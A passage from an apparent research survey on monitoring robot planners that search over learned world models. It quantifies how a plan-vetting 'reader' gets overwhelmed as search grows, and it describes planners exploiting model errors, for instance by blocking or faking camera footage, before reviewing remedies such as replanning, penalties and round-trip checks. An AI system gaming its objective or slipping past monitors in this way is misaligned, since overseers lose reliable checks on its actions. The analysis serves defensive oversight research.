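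| Tiresias | Two learned rankings | Instruction, eight imagined videos | Reasons for the rankings |
| ThinkJEPA | Nothing yet; it only forecasts | The VLM's latents, with a reader | The predicted latents |
| Steerable Policies | A VLM's written reasoning | Reasoning and commands | How the VLA interprets a command |

### Why search strains a reader

If the planner's objective is unreadable, an overseer can still use a reader to veto bad plans. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans. Ten of them only look good, for example because they block the camera, and the planner's score ranks all ten above the other 990. The overseer rejects every plan the reader flags as bad, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring plan left. If the reader misses even one of the ten, the robot carries out a bad plan.

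If the reader catches each of *k* bad plans independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one gets through is

*P* = 1 − *q*^*k*.

| Bad plans the reader catches | 1,000 plans, 10 bad | 10,000 plans, 100 bad |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

With ten times as many plans, the reader has to miss only a tenth as many bad ones to keep the risk the same.

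The calculation assumes that the bad plans outscore all the good ones. If they scored no better than the good ones, the reader that catches 90% would leave about one bad plan among 991, and the robot would carry it out only about 0.1% of the time. Most of the danger therefore comes from the bad plans' higher scores. The calculation also assumes that the share of bad plans stays at 1% as the search grows. That share could rise, because a method like CEM concentrates its search around plans that have scored well so far.

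The reader's errors are also unlikely to be independent. If all ten bad plans block the camera in the same way, the reader will probably catch all of them or none. With the weaker reader, the chance of failure is 10% however many plans use that trick, but 19% if the plans use two unrelated tricks. The number of different tricks therefore matters more than the number of plans. Repeating the search with the same reader doesn't help, because a reader that misses a shared trick will miss it every time. A second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes.

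Reader errors that correlate with the planner's score are much worse. The reader might catch 99% of ordinary bad plans in tests but miss more of the bad plans that score highest. If it has only a 50% chance of catching each of ten such plans, at least one gets through 99.9% of the time. A human simulator is prone to this whenever people's judgements of the footage also determine the score, because a plan that fakes the footage both scores well and passes the reader. If developers add the reader's output to the score, the search will directly favour plans that the reader wrongly passes.

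### Planners that exploit their world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this kind of exploitation in latent world models. After every round of a CEM search, they ran the current plan in the simulator. With the DINO-WM model on the Wall task, success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's predicted cost kept falling throughout. At round 30, the current plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point by then.

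The losses varied widely across the 13 combinations of model, task and search method that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less.

They also tested whether anything in the model's prediction distinguishes failing plans from successful ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Wall, the predicted cost got 0.51 and the best of several novelty detectors got 0.56. The best result on a task with a cube was 0.63. In nearly all the failing plans, the predicted ending looked as ordinary as a real frame.

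A concept probe on the predicted latents would probably fail here too. Even a direct translator would output "at the goal", because the model wrongly predicts that state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found the same gap between encoding and prediction, but here a search procedure also selects for it.

Tian and colleagues traced the fault on the Wall task to the training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, and the planner exploited this mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. The model's validation loss looked normal. Success rose to 82% after fine-tuning on corrected positions.

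Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated errors in the goal from errors in the prediction. On Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, they calculated the same cost, the distance to the goal picture, for the frame the model predicted and the frame the simulator reached. The cost distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on the simulator's frames, but 0.54 on the predicted frames. The cost was therefore a good objective, but the planner was optimising a bad estimate of it.

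They also describe how such errors grow with search. Let the predicted cost of a plan be its real cost plus an error with standard deviation *σ*. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, and the *N* candidates hardly differ in reality, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about

*σ* √(2 ln *N*).

The formula gives 3.0*σ* for 90 candidates and 4.3*σ* for 9,000, so a hundredfold larger search increases how much the planner overrates its chosen plan by only about 40%. This is a much milder effect than in the worked example, where a few plans have errors large enough to make them score above all the others. Which case applies to a given planner depends on whether its world contains such plans. The formula also assumes a fixed set of candidates, whereas CEM shifts its candidates towards the model's errors as it searches, so Jia and colleagues treat the formula as a prediction to test.

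The test mostly supported them. With four times as much search on Metaworld, the predicted cost fell in 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM solved 43 tasks instead of 45. Another model solved 34 instead of 27, a change that could be due to chance.

#### Failures with a different cause

Many planners fail because they search too little. On PushT, where a robot pushes a block into position, Jia and colleagues gave the model a known solution whenever CEM had failed. In 17 of 20 failures, the model assigned that solution a lower cost than any of the 900 recorded candidates, so the planner would have chosen it if CEM had tried it.

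*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that an improved version of the cross-entropy method (CEM) beat the standard planner in all nine settings tested, with the same models and cost functions. In *IMWM* (2026), replacing the learned predictor with the true simulator hardly improved planning. A high failure rate alone is therefore not evidence that a planner exploits its model.

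Compressing a planner can change why it usually fails, even without new training. When Jia and colleagues stored the weights of DINO-WM's predictor with only 6 bits each, the share of PushT failures caused by misjudged plans rose from 22% to 80%. Developers often compress models this way to run them on cheaper hardware, so they should test the compressed version.

### Possible remedies

#### Searching less

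The simplest remedy is to stop early. On Wall, stopping after 11 rounds would have kept the 56% success rate. But this requires knowing when to stop, and 56% is still well below the corrected model's rate. LaLa-World's language-model planners search much less, with at most 96 imagined futures. This may leave fewer chances to exploit the predictor, but nobody measured that.

Frequent replanning also limits the damage, because the robot sees what actually happened and can correct its course. CEM's success on Wall reached 88% when it stopped each search after ten rounds and could make a second plan. But the benefit isn't reliable. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), replanning after every step raised success only from 23% to 30% when the model looked five steps ahead. Replanning also can't undo harm that the first plan has already caused.

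#### Scoring cautiously

Other remedies penalise plans that the model is likely to misjudge. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on the Wall task from 39% to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks. Penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagreed gave a success rate of 61%.

Tian and colleagues got further with a round-trip check. A small network *g* looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total movement commanded between them. The check compares this with the total *s*(*a*) of the actions in the plan and adds the mismatch to the predicted cost:

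cost + *λ* · average of ‖ *g*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁) − *s*(*a*ₜ) ‖²,

where *λ* sets the weight. If the planned actions add up to 10 units but the predicted states look like the result of 4, the mismatch is 36. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. It brought no significant gain for the planners that had rarely lost a solved problem, and one of them fell from 67% to 52%.

The network *g* is a reader inside the search, since it turns latents into a quantity that people can check. It worked well over 30 rounds of search. With 60 rounds, success on Wall fell to 65%, although it hardly changed on two other tasks. This is some evidence that a reader inside the objective can work well in a search of one length but less well in a longer one.

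*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also uses a decoder in its objective. It decodes a description of the final state from the predicted latent and scores how well the description matches the goal. This kind of objective is easier to understand than a distance alone, but the search can also exploit errors in the decoder.

Staying close to recorded demonstrations avoids much of the problem. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues had the robot carry out the average of the 30 most relevant recorded movements, without using the model. This solved 127 tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among the same 30 recordings. Averaging did badly on Wall, where demonstrations pass through the door at different times. It also needs the hand's final position and many demonstrations of similar tasks.

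#### Training on the planner's own choices

A reader trained on ordinary plans gets few examples of the plans that a search selects. Developers could run the search, check which of the selected plans are actually bad, add them to the reader's training data and repeat. Wu and colleagues do part of this by training their path ranking on candidates from their own proposal network. The ranking also raised success from 11% to 49% on proposals from a different planner. But beyond about 128 candidates, success levelled off while the best available candidate kept improving, so the ranking was not picking out the better candidates that a wider search produced.

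Jia and colleagues trained new rankings on plans that CEM had tried on PushT, and none beat the model's own cost. This is weak evidence against the approach because there was little room to improve. The model's own cost already picked a successful plan in 44 of 64 tasks, and a perfect choice among the recorded plans would have succeeded in only 47. According to Tian and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues instead fine-tune the world model on deliberately perturbed trajectories. Each round of this training removes the errors that the last search found, but the next search may find others.

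Most of these experiments concern predicted costs, and none of them tests a reader for a concept such as "fragile" or "hurt" against a planner's search. Tian and colleagues' method would work for such a test. After every round of search, testers would record the reader's output and run the plan in a simulator to see whether the reader's errors become more common as the search continues. They should use the same amount of search as the finished robot, and check the results with a second reader that the search doesn't use.

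The test would need many bad plans. If a reader catches all 300 plans in a set of independent examples, testers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such plans. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 examples. A simulator can supply that many labels for where a cup ends up, but people would have to label plans for harm or coercion.
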